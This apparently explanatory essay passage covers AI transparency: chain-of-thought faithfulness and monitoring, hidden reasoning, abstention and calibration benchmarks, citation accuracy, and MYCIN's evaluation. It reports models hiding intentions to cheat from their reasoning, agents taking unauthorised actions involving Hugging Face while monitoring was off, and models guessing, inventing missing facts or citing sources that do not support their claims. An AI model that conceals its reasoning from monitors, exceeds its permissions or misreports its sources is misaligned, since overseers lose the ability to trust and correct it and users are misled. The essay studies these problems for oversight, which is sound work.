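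Some switches may also have happened by chance. Young tried a sixth kind of hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers changed. If about as many of the 650 switches in the table's first row happened by chance, the model had no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

Even the best of these numbers is far from what MYCIN offered. Its trace included every rule that had changed the answer, although it could omit the medical reason for a rule.

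### Monitoring an unreliable trace

An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful, because it may reveal misconduct even if it leaves out some of the model's reasoning. A company can have a second model read the chains of thought and flag any that mention deceiving a user or evading a restriction. Korbak and colleagues proposed this in a 2025 paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, as one part of a strategy for overseeing AI, and called it a new and fragile opportunity.

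The study by Li and colleagues shows why faithfulness and usefulness for monitoring need separate tests. In the experiment with hints from an authority, a monitor correctly told changed answers from unchanged ones, although the researchers couldn't find the mechanism behind the change. In the software security experiment, the researchers found relevant information inside the models, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common outcome, even with the reference answer.

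*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) breaks monitoring down into five conditions. The model must need a chain of thought for complex reasoning, the text must be readable, the text must reflect the actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must reveal more than watching the model's actions alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some relevant measurements, but none has reported on all five conditions.

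Developers can unintentionally undermine the third condition. If training penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing that it intends to. Davies and Bearman cite this as a reason not to train directly against particular content in the chain of thought.

Monitoring also helps only when it is running. Davies and Bearman discuss an incident in which OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity, but it wasn't running at the time. The reasoning could have been read, so the limits of neural networks don't explain why it wasn't.

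### Hiding the reasoning from users

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, and showed users a summary in place of the raw chain of thought. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the announcement, listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought as considerations. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the model can write its reasoning freely, so the company should not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users. It also did not want to show users reasoning that had not been trained in this way.

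Four months later, DeepSeek made the opposite choice and let users read the full chain of thought of its R1 model, which performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also published the weights, so anyone could run the model and see the reasoning without the company's permission.

Hiding o1's reasoning was very likely a product decision, since R1 shows its reasoning and displaying text that a model has already written doesn't make the model less capable. OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning Young could read and test.

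OpenAI's argument about monitoring still has some merit, because a company that shows raw reasoning to millions of people will be tempted to train it to look presentable, which could make it less informative. But this is a reason not to train the reasoning, and a company can show untrained reasoning with a warning. The competitive reason is easier to understand, since rivals can use a model's chains of thought to train their own models. Davies and Bearman accept this as a legitimate concern, along with the risk that the text contains dangerous information. They recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the raw text, so that someone other than the company could check it without making it public.

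Young's results suggest how much users lose when they see only the answer. A keyword search, which is cruder than the main test, found references to the hints in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found references to the hint that had changed the model's answer in 93.0% of chains of thought and 0.0% of final answers.

A summary is somewhere between the two. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues that measured how much summaries and full traces help someone predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with the reader's ability and whether they could see the original prompt. A summary is also another piece of generated text, and its reader can't tell what it omits.

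In 2026, companies still differed in how much of their models' reasoning they showed. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered developers a mode that returned raw reasoning, while OpenAI's reasoning models returned only summaries. Google displayed the full text in one of its developer consoles, but its programming interface returned a signed code instead.

### Models that need less written reasoning

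By late 2026 the newest models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which was a more serious problem than hidden text. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and that the model could complete far more tasks with no chain of thought. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it said the chain of thought was still legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

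Some research models carry out intermediate steps as internal states that never become text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested whether monitors could detect reliance on a hint in such models. Translating the hidden steps into words and training a monitor on the result worked for mathematics, but not for question answering. No company has confirmed using this design in a leading product. Press reports claimed that GPT-6 Astra passes information through the same layers repeatedly, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Such a design would let the model do more reasoning before writing anything.

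It isn't yet clear whether this decline results from greater capability or from a product decision. A model that can solve a problem without notes is more capable, and some decline may come with any improvement. But a company chooses its model's architecture, and designs differ in how much reasoning they allow outside the text. Settling the question would require comparing GPT-6 Astra with an equally capable model that still had to write its reasoning down. OpenAI's earlier models were easier to monitor, but they can't serve as the comparison because they were also weaker. OpenAI did, however, know about the decline when it chose to release GPT-6 Astra.

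## Declining to answer when confidence was low

A system that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong gives some protection to users who can't check how it reaches its answers. BASEBALL and QA3 declined when their stored facts gave no answer. Declining was harder for Watson, because it nearly always found some answer and had to determine whether that answer was good enough to give.

### How Watson weighed an answer

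Ferrucci and colleagues use the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country" as an example. Watson first identified the type of answer the clue required, in this case a country. It then searched its stored encyclopedias, news articles and databases (it had no web access during play) and collected several hundred candidate answers. A quick filter cut these to about 100. If the right answer wasn't among the candidates, no later step could recover it, and for about 15% of questions it was missing from the top 250.

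For each remaining candidate, Watson searched again with the candidate added to the query, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence. The scorers caught different mistakes. One clue asked who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and Watson found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counted shared words would rate Ford and Nixon almost equally, but another that analysed the sentence's structure could identify Nixon as the recipient.

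Ferrucci and colleagues compare the evidence for Argentina and Bolivia as answers to the Chile clue in an evidence profile, a chart that groups the scores under a few headings. Bolivia scored well on popularity because a border dispute had often been in the news, and a simple search engine would have favoured Bolivia. Argentina had strong support from geography, the wording of the passages and the reliability of the sources, and Watson correctly preferred it.

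Watson also merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", to combine their evidence. It then turned the scores into a probability. Murdock and Tesauro explain in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* that it multiplied each score by a weight, added the results to get a total, E, and calculated its confidence as 1/(1 + e^−E). A total of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. Watson learned the weights from 25,000 old *Jeopardy!* clues with known answers. The IBM team also tried decision trees and neural networks, but this fairly simple formula worked best.

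### The threshold for buzzing

Watson tried to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold calculated by a separate strategy program. In *Jeopardy!*, a right answer earns the value of the clue and a wrong one loses the same amount. A player who answers with confidence p therefore gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 times the clue's value on average, which is positive only if p is above 50%.

Watson's confidence threshold for buzzing also depended on the state of the game. Near the end, Watson could simulate the rest of the match to decide whether to buzz. The aim was to win, which didn't always favour caution, since a player who is far behind may do well to risk an answer that is probably wrong. The rules also required Watson to answer a few special clues, however low its confidence was.

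By 2010, Watson was right about 85% of the time when it attempted the 70% of clues on which it was most confident. Out of 100 clues, it would decline 30, get about 60 right and get about 10 wrong. Ferrucci and colleagues' results suggest it would have got around 70 right if it had answered all 100. By declining 30, it therefore gave up roughly 10 right answers and avoided roughly 20 wrong ones.

Watson's predecessor, PIQUANT, could not have achieved high accuracy by answering only when it was confident. IBM had spent six years developing it, and it ranked roughly in the top five in the leading annual question-answering competition. Ferrucci and colleagues spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tested it on 500 clues. It answered 13% correctly overall, and 47% of the 5% on which it was most confident. A second system, OpenEphyra, did not produce reliable confidence estimates.

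The competition that shaped PIQUANT had not made confidence a primary measure. *Jeopardy!* deducts money for wrong answers, so IBM's researchers spent about three years building Watson to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Watson is therefore not typical of question-answering systems before language models.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Watson needed a special component to estimate its confidence. A language model already assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability it gives to the letter B can be used as its confidence in option B on a multiple-choice question.

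Training on text tends to make these probabilities accurate. The standard training method penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives its favoured option 90% and the other option 10%, but the favoured option is right only 70% of the time. Its average penalty is −(0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1), or about 0.76. If it gave the options 70% and 30% instead, the penalty would fall to about 0.61. Training therefore pushes the model away from overconfidence as a side effect.

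Post-training can make a model less well calibrated. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but much less closely afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the two charts. Later work on smaller models has narrowed down which stage of training causes the damage. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had preference training. The version with preference training was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

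That paper's explanation is that imitating examples rewards accurate probabilities, but preference training, which favours one response over another, does not. If the people comparing responses like a confident tone, preference training may also encourage overconfidence directly, much as it can encourage sycophancy, the habit of slanting answers to please the user.

The loss is partly reversible. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses a small base model to correct the confidence of a larger post-trained one. The method reduced GPT-4o's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from about 21 percentage points to 7. A company could apply such a correction without making its model worse at answering questions.

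Good calibration alone doesn't make a model decline. If someone asks a base model for an obscure person's birthday, it will write a date, because a date usually follows such a question. It may correctly give that date a very low probability, but it has no threshold below which it declines to answer. Conversely, an overconfident system can still decline well if it reliably gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, because its makers can set the threshold higher. The makers of an assistant have to make it decline when its confidence is low, usually by training it to write "I don't know" at the right times.

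### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Kalai and three colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that the field has been training models to guess when they are unsure. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 of them right by luck, and scores about 70. The second model ranks higher, although it gave about 30 wrong answers and the first gave none.

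Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its marking guide than a passable answer that contains invented facts. They conclude that adding a few special tests for invented answers won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

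They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If a model's confidence in its answer is p, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

With a threshold of 0.8, the penalty for a wrong answer is 4 points. If a model is 60% sure of its answer, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 point, so it should decline. Under ordinary grading, the expected score for the same guess is +0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, so a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, as it did for Watson in *Jeopardy!*.

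Putting the threshold in the question has an advantage over simply punishing mistakes. People disagree about how cautious a model should be, and a hospital needs a higher threshold than a pub quiz does. A model that responded properly to any stated threshold could suit both, and its users would regain something like Watson's adjustable setting. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can do this, but they report one failure. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

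Their account of the incentive is convincing because the arithmetic is hard to dispute. It is less convincing as an explanation of why any particular product behaved as it did. A company can penalise wrong answers in its own training, whatever scoring rule public benchmarks use. A company that doesn't, perhaps because it wants to do well on leaderboards, is still responsible for that decision.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that invented answers are inevitable only for base models. As proof, they describe a simple system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This shows that a system can avoid inventing answers, but it is little evidence that a useful assistant can, because the system they describe can do almost nothing. A leading model that declined when it should would be better evidence.

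### Questions with no good answer

Every *Jeopardy!* clue has an answer, so the only uncertainty was whether Watson had found it. Users of assistants also ask questions that nobody could answer as written. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. The question omits the dog's weight, so the right response is to ask for it.

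Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rested on a false premise, some had no known answer, and others had gone out of date. The researchers also deleted necessary information from ordinary mathematics and science problems. They counted a response as an abstention if it amounted to "I don't know," pointed out the problem with the question, or expressed uncertainty. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones.

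Training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. One study compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, so each pair differed mainly in the additional training. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often when they should have. The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects in which reasoning training helps most. When a question lacked necessary information, the models often made it up and then solved the resulting problem. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but not its ability to spot unanswerable ones.

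The chains of thought often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answers. This suggests that the models had some of the information they needed to decline but had been trained to give a definite answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is the cause. If a model earns points only for correct final answers, and every training problem has one, training never rewards it for saying that a problem can't be solved.

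Post-training as a whole had mixed effects on abstention. In Tülu 3, a series of open models, learning from examples and then from preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the later reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced it. The improvement from preference training is compatible with the finding that such training damages calibration, because the calibration study measured the probabilities behind a model's answers, while the abstention study measured whether the model's text admitted a problem. A model can learn to use phrases that express uncertainty while its underlying confidence becomes less accurate.

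These results have limits. An automatic judge identified abstentions, and its labels matched those of human markers on 88% of a sample. The main comparison involved only two reasoning models, and changing the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. All the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Encouragingly, adding an instruction that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without many unnecessary refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness, but a company can add such an instruction in minutes.

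### The most accurate models and the best abstainers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent test that penalises mistakes on 6,000 difficult factual questions, on subjects such as law, health and software. Models must answer from memory, without search. They are told to answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

The test reports accuracy, a hallucination rate and a net score. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. People often mistake this rate for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

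When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, which works out to about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36% and about 31 wrong answers per 100. Google's Gemini 3 Flash later had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*.

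Ten months later, Google's Gemini 4 Argon behaved very differently. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, compares the model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The last row of the table shows both models' scores under the 4-point penalty that Kalai and colleagues' rule gives for a threshold of 0.8. The counts of wrong and other responses are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

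| Per 100 questions | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 63 | 50 |
| Wrong | 19 | 7.5 |
| Declined or partly right | 18 | 42.5 |
| Hallucination rate | 51% | 15% |
| Published net score (1 point off per mistake) | 43 | 42 |
| Score with 4 points off per mistake | −13 | 20 |

The two models are nearly equal when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one. GPT-6 Astra is clearly better for someone who wants as many right answers as possible and can check them easily, while Argon is much better for someone who would act on a wrong answer. The last row is a little unfair to GPT-6 Astra, because it might have declined more often if someone had told it about the larger penalty.

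Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Because the questions changed, the fall from 15% to 4% does not show that Argon improved. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies it got about 22 questions in 100 wrong, for a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Argon's net score was outside the top three, which means it got fewer than half the questions right.

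Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures imply an accuracy of about 59% and about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Compared with Claude Fable 5.1, Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers and about 17 fewer wrong ones, a trade similar to the one Watson made.

A low hallucination rate means little by itself. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer, which would have been most of the test. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have had a hallucination rate of zero, and its net score of zero would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in 2025.

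### Whether the loss was necessary

Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability, the same as GPT-6 Astra, and came within two points of that model on a demanding test of work at a computer terminal, so weak ability doesn't explain why it declines to answer. Makers therefore did not have to stop their models from declining short factual questions to make them this capable. The high hallucination rates of other leading models seem to result from product decisions, mostly about what to reward in training.

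The match in ability isn't perfect. Artificial Analysis attributes part of Argon's rise on the general index to its lower hallucination rate, so the index partly reflects the behaviour in question. Argon's accuracy was also 5 points below that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of that drop may come from lucky guesses that Argon no longer makes, and that part would matter only to someone who counts right answers and ignores wrong ones.

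The 4% rate also comes from a test that includes an instruction to decline when unsure, which users seldom give. An assistant that declines well when instructed might guess freely in an ordinary conversation. Its maker could include the instruction in every conversation, but more users would then get "I don't know" as an answer.

Long answers are a harder case. Watson gave one short answer at a time, so it could use a single confidence score to decide whether to answer. An assistant's essay might contain 20 factual claims. If each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A rule that required 80% confidence in the whole essay would block it, although 19 of the 20 claims are probably right. The reader needs an essay that omits or flags the doubtful claim, and a test of short factual questions can't show whether Argon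 would write one.

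## Answers that showed where they came from

Even when an assistant doesn't flag its doubtful claims, a reader can check them if the answer names a source. Early web search engines always named their sources, because their answers were lists of other people's pages.

### How a search engine ranks pages

For each query, a search engine uses its index of the words on each page to collect candidate pages. It then scores each candidate for relevance and sorts them, as Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) explain in *Rethinking Search*.

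In Google's 1998 prototype, part of that score was PageRank, which treats a link as a vote. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. Ignoring a small correction, a page with a score of 6 that links to three pages passes 2 to each. A link from an important page therefore counts for more than one from an obscure page.

### What a list of links gave the reader

Shah and Bender imagine someone who asks a search engine, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages come from local governments, charities, religious groups and predatory organisations. A list of results shows each source separately, and the web addresses give some idea of who is behind each offer. The reader also learns what kinds of help exist, which may matter more than any single result.

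A list of results can also reveal disagreement. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) labelled Google's first ten results for a set of questions as answering yes, no or mixed. All ten had the same label for only 16% of the questions. That figure overstates the disagreement, because one "mixed" result among nine "yes" results counted as disagreement, and the researchers judged each result only by its title, address and short excerpt. Still, a reader scanning the page would often have seen that the answer was in dispute.

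The list had serious weaknesses. Search companies keep their ranking formulas secret, so a reader can't tell why one page comes first. Site owners adjust their pages to rank higher, and Shah and Bender concede that this puts misinformation next to credible sources. PageRank measures how much other sites link to a page, not whether the page is true. Readers rarely look past the first ten results, and often not past the third, so they miss much of the list's variety.

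A generated answer can handle a question with a false premise better than search results can. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. A search engine looks for pages that match the question, so a loaded question can easily bring up pages that share its premise.

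### From ten links to one answer

Google began displaying a single answer above its list of links long before it used language models to write answers. Its featured snippets, introduced in 2014, copied a short passage from one web page. In 2021, Google responded to the query "What is the ugliest language in India?" with a snippet that named Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. The answer came from another website, but its position above the links made it look like Google's own.

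Voice assistants narrowed the choice further, because ten links are tedious to hear read aloud. MIT Technology Review noted in 2022 that some still named their source by starting with a phrase such as "Here's what I found on Wikipedia".

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no access to the web and answered from information stored in its parameters, so it had no source to show for its answers. OpenAI added web browsing in 2023 and a fuller search feature in 2024.

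In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, which are generated summaries with links. In 2025 it added AI Mode, which replaces the usual results page with a conversation. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Smith, 2026) found that an AI Overview appeared above the ordinary results for 51.5% of a representative set of real queries. It also found that the ordinary results were more likely to include popular, government and educational sites, while AI Overviews drew more on Google-owned content.

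### The proposal to replace the index

Metzler and three colleagues at Google had suggested a more radical change in 2021: getting rid of the index. Training a model on all the pages would replace indexing, and running the model would replace retrieval and ranking. They presented this as a research idea, not a plan for any Google product.

"Rethinking Search" proposed a system that would cite sources in its answers. The paper called existing language models "dilettantes" because they had absorbed many statements but could not point to the documents that supported them. Asked about the health benefits and risks of red wine, the proposed system would write a balanced summary with references, much like a good Wikipedia article.

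To make this possible, the model would have to learn which documents contained which statements. One option was to give every document its own token, so that the model could produce a reference the same way it produces a word. On the web, the vocabulary would grow without limit as new pages appeared, and the model might need further training before it could cite each one. Metzler and colleagues left these problems open.

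They also considered a simpler method, in which an ordinary language model writes the text and a separate process finds references for it afterwards. They warned that the references might not match the text.

The leading companies kept the index and connected a language model to it. Current systems can therefore cite a page published this morning, which would be hard for a model that had to learn each page in training.

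### Which objections have lasted

Shah and Bender thought the proposal misunderstood both language models and readers. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 have since undermined their technical argument by solving difficult mathematics problems that the models could not have copied. Shah and Bender had written that a model trained to predict words could not reason about numbers or time, and answered such questions correctly only when it happened to reproduce suitable text from its training data.

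They also gave the example of an American who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse without knowing that it depends on their insurer. They expected a model to produce something that looked like a phone number, whereas a human specialist would ask about the insurance. They thought matching the specialist would take "science-fiction level advances in technology". An assistant can now ask about the insurance, but tests by Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that it will often fail to notice that information is missing.

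Their objections about readers don't depend on how capable the model is. One is that a direct answer seems final, while a list encourages readers to look further. Another is that combining several sources into one text hides how much they differ. Benno Stein, a German search researcher, told MIT Technology Review that even perfect technology would not solve this, because many questions have no single good answer.

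Kirsten and colleagues' comparison supports these objections. The generated answers to their yes-or-no questions were definite 74% of the time and mixed 26%. The researchers repeated the questions after five minutes, with the models' randomness set to zero where possible, and between 9% and 27% of the answers changed category, depending on the system. Google's AI Overview first gave the correct answer that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then gave the opposite answer five minutes later. Someone who asked only once would have had no sign that the answer was unstable.

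### How an assistant adds citations

An assistant with web search turns the question into one or more search queries. An ordinary search engine returns pages, and the software places text from them in the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer and inserts markers that link its sentences to those pages.

This procedure does not guarantee that a sentence comes from the page it cites, because the model draws on both the retrieved text and what it learned in training. Even when the link works, the model may have written a claim from its training and attached a page on the same subject, merged facts from two pages and cited only one, or left out a condition that the page includes.

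*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citing a real source that doesn't support the claim from citing a source that doesn't exist. Software can catch many invented sources by trying to open the link, but a person or another model has to read a real page to find out whether it supports the claim.

A single answer can contain several such failures. In June 2025, Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini attributed part of its answer to a Radio France programme, but the link led to a British newspaper's video, which contained none of the information. Gemini also presented the programme, which was satire, as a factual report.

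Anthropic offers developers citations that identify the exact characters in a document that a claim relies on, so a reader doesn't have to search a long page for the passage. The passage may still fail to support the claim, but the reader can check that in seconds.

### How often the sources support the claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions that required web searches. For each citation they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. Another model judged the last two. These are the results for five of the models:

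| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column is probably too harsh, because the test treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it and failed any claim the judge was uncertain about. On an earlier benchmark described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The gap between working links and supported claims is more informative than either set of percentages, because a reader who only glances at a citation will notice a broken link but not an unsupported claim.

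More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. The researchers suspect that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

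A report can also mislead when each of its citations supports part of what it says. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied conclusions that were stronger than the cited evidence as a whole. One report concluded that a newer image-generation method looked more promising than the one used by the image generator Stable Diffusion. A paper it cited reported that human judges preferred the newer method, but also included a benchmark on which the older one scored higher.

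To find such cases, the researchers had one agent search the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion and another search for evidence against it. A model then rated how far the conclusion overstated the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5, with 3 or higher counting as a material overstatement. Across four sets of questions, about a quarter of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 were rated 3 or higher, compared with about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research.

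Singha Roy and colleagues also found that another OpenAI model, GPT Luna 5.6, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. They think reading full documents would reduce overstatement, but how much a system reads can't explain most of the difference between systems, since Luna was one of the two models that overstated least.

In the largest study by human judges, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess 2,709 answers about news from the free versions of four assistants. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including missing sources and sources that didn't support the claims. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate was about 18%.

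The broadcasters compete with assistants for readers, so they have an interest in the result. They also told the assistants to use their own material where possible, which most users wouldn't do. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one, which suggests that the products were improving. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in July 2026, when the answers were more than a year old.

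### Whether readers open the links

Readers using an ordinary list of search results usually had to open a page to get the answer, so they saw the source whether or not they meant to check it. When a system generates the answer, readers already have what they wanted, and opening the source is extra work.

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). This figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how many of the links in a given answer they open. According to the EBU report, the *Financial Times* had seen a fall of 25% to 30% in readers arriving from search, although other changes in search may have contributed. In a separate BBC survey, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, which gives them little reason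 to check.

### Whether makers had to drop the sources

Leaving sources out of ChatGPT in 2022 was a product decision. A year earlier, OpenAI had published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited the pages it used. Connecting ChatGPT to a search engine would have made it slower and more expensive to run, but would not have required a different kind of model.

Kirsten and colleagues found the same choice within a single model, GPT-4o. They tested one version that always searched the web and another that decided whether to search. The median number of links, averaged over their sets of queries, was four for the first version and zero for the second. The version with optional search correctly named the capitals of all 249 countries and territories on a list without searching once, while Google's AI Overviews cited pages and still gave Atlanta as the capital of the country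 of Georgia. But when the researchers asked for the cause of death of the boxer Ricky Hatton, who had just died, the version with optional search answered that he was alive. Making search optional saves a company time and money on easy questions, but it leaves users without the links they need to spot an error like this one.

The company that makes a system also largely decides whether users see rival answers. Google still shows ordinary results below its AI Overviews. Stein suggested that search engines could set out the arguments for different views, but doubted that people who never look at the second page of results would read them. A company may give a single answer because most users want one, but it could still choose to show others.

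Citations that reliably support their claims are harder to restore. A search engine's excerpt matches its source because software copied it, and an assistant could also print a copied passage beside each factual claim. That would work for a date or a dosage, but a conclusion drawn from 30 papers may not appear in any of them. Then no single passage can confirm it, and a reader has to read the papers to check it.

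## A scope small enough to test and repair

MYCIN's makers had decided in advance what the program was for, so they could look for mistakes before anyone relied on it, whereas a reader who follows a citation can catch one mistake at a time. When someone asked MYCIN how to treat pneumococcal pneumonia, it listed the infections it covered: bacteremia, meningitis and cystitis.

### Testing MYCIN on ten patients

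The team's first two evaluations of MYCIN used 15 cases of bacteremia each, and both times specialists approved of about 75% of its advice. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the MYCIN team's book, explains why this figure was hard to interpret. The specialists knew they were judging a computer and may have been stricter for that reason, and nobody knew what score a human expert would get. The evaluations were also slow, and some specialists in the second one took more than a year to return their forms.

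*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's rules for meningitis picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous disease. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The tenth recommendation was the treatment the patient had received. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions rated all ten recommendations for each case without knowing who had written them or that one came from a program.

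| Source of the recommendation | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which it missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the study shows that it was about as good as the specialists, not better. Many of its bad ratings reflected disagreement among the judges. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone, and the other four judges rejected this because they would have added a second drug. The study also left out an important step, in which a physician examines a patient and types in the findings.

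Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are very few, though they mention several hundred others from less formal testing. Ten could be informative only because they all involved one disease, and a physician could make sure they included its main types.

### Tracing an error to a missing rule

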